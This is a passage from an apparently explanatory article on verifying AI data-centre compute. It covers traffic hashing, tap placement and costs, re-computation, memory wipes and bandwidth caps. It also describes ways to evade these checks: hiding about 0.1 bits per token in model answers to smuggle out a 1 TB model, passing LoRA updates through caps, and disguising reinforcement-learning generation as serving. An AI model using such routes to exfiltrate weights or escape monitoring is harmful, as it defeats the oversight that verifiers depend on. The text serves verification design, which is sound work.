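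Hashes of very short messages could reveal what the messages contain. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and look for matches. The paper therefore recommends sending at least ten tokens together or calculating each hash over a larger group of messages.

The paper estimates that the operator of a cluster with 100,000 chips one generation newer than the A100 would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Nobody has yet tested the full design on real hardware.

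The hashes don't show what the chips did with the data, and an operator could hide information in a model's answers. Small variations in the calculations can change which token a model chooses, so even a checker who repeats the work has to accept some differences. The paper estimates that an operator could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. At that rate, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of the room for hidden data.

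### Re-computation and memory checks

Repeating the recorded work on a trusted cluster turns the traffic records into evidence about the work itself. According to Cankaya, such a system could also verify that an operator runs only approved models.

How much the taps record depends on where they are:

| Location of the taps | What they capture | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
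| Edge of the site | Prompts, answers and commands | Less than 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models loaded, data read and checkpoints saved | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | A random sample of gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2 to 1.5% |

These costs do not include the trusted cluster. Copper links inside racks are harder to tap because a passive splitter doesn't work on them. Cankaya expects that a solution will need at least a year of development before manufacturing can start.

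Memory checks would limit what a pod can keep between inspections. The verifier could fill a pod's memory with random data and ask for it back, which would leave no room for a hidden model. The operator would then reload an approved model through a fast one-way link.

Such wipes would make the bandwidth cap more effective, because anyone hiding a training run would have to bring the partly trained model back through the cap after each wipe. For 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, this takes 39 hours at 1 MB per second, so a daily wipe would interrupt the transfer. Stronger compression would shorten the transfer, and small LoRA updates could still get through, so the verifier might have to wipe the pods more often. Wiping a pod's 5.1 TB of fast memory by filling it over a 100 Gbps link takes about seven minutes, not counting the time to read the data back, reload the model or wipe the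 servers' other memory.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a more demanding check, in which operators account for more than 95% of their computation. This would prevent them from secretly using more than 5% of it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Generating these attempts is easy to mistake for serving when looking at power and traffic signals.

### Whether the stronger checks should be the minimum

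The reason to start with these stronger checks is that distinguishing training from inference is becoming less informative. Baker and colleagues point out that models may produce a growing share of the data used to train other models. A verifier who can't examine content also can't tell whether an operator is serving an approved model or a prohibited one.

Lucid Computing replies that traffic limits can be deployed sooner, because the limiters use standard network parts and developers don't have to make their calculations repeatable. It also argues that they protect secrets better, because the verifier needs neither the weights nor unencrypted user data, and the two sides don't have to agree on a facility that can safely hold both. Lucid accepts that its guarantees are weaker and presents traffic limits as a first phase, with taps and re-computation to follow.

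Lucid's argument is strongest for re-computation, which needs a facility that both sides trust, and weaker for recording hashes at the edge of the site. The hashing system's designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. If the device passes its security tests, operators could start recording traffic while the two sides are still negotiating over the facility. An operator who cheated in the meantime would risk discovery once checks began.

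The operator would have to keep its customers' conversations until then, which would create a privacy risk and may conflict with data protection law. The parties would need to agree on how long to store the data and who could demand access to it.
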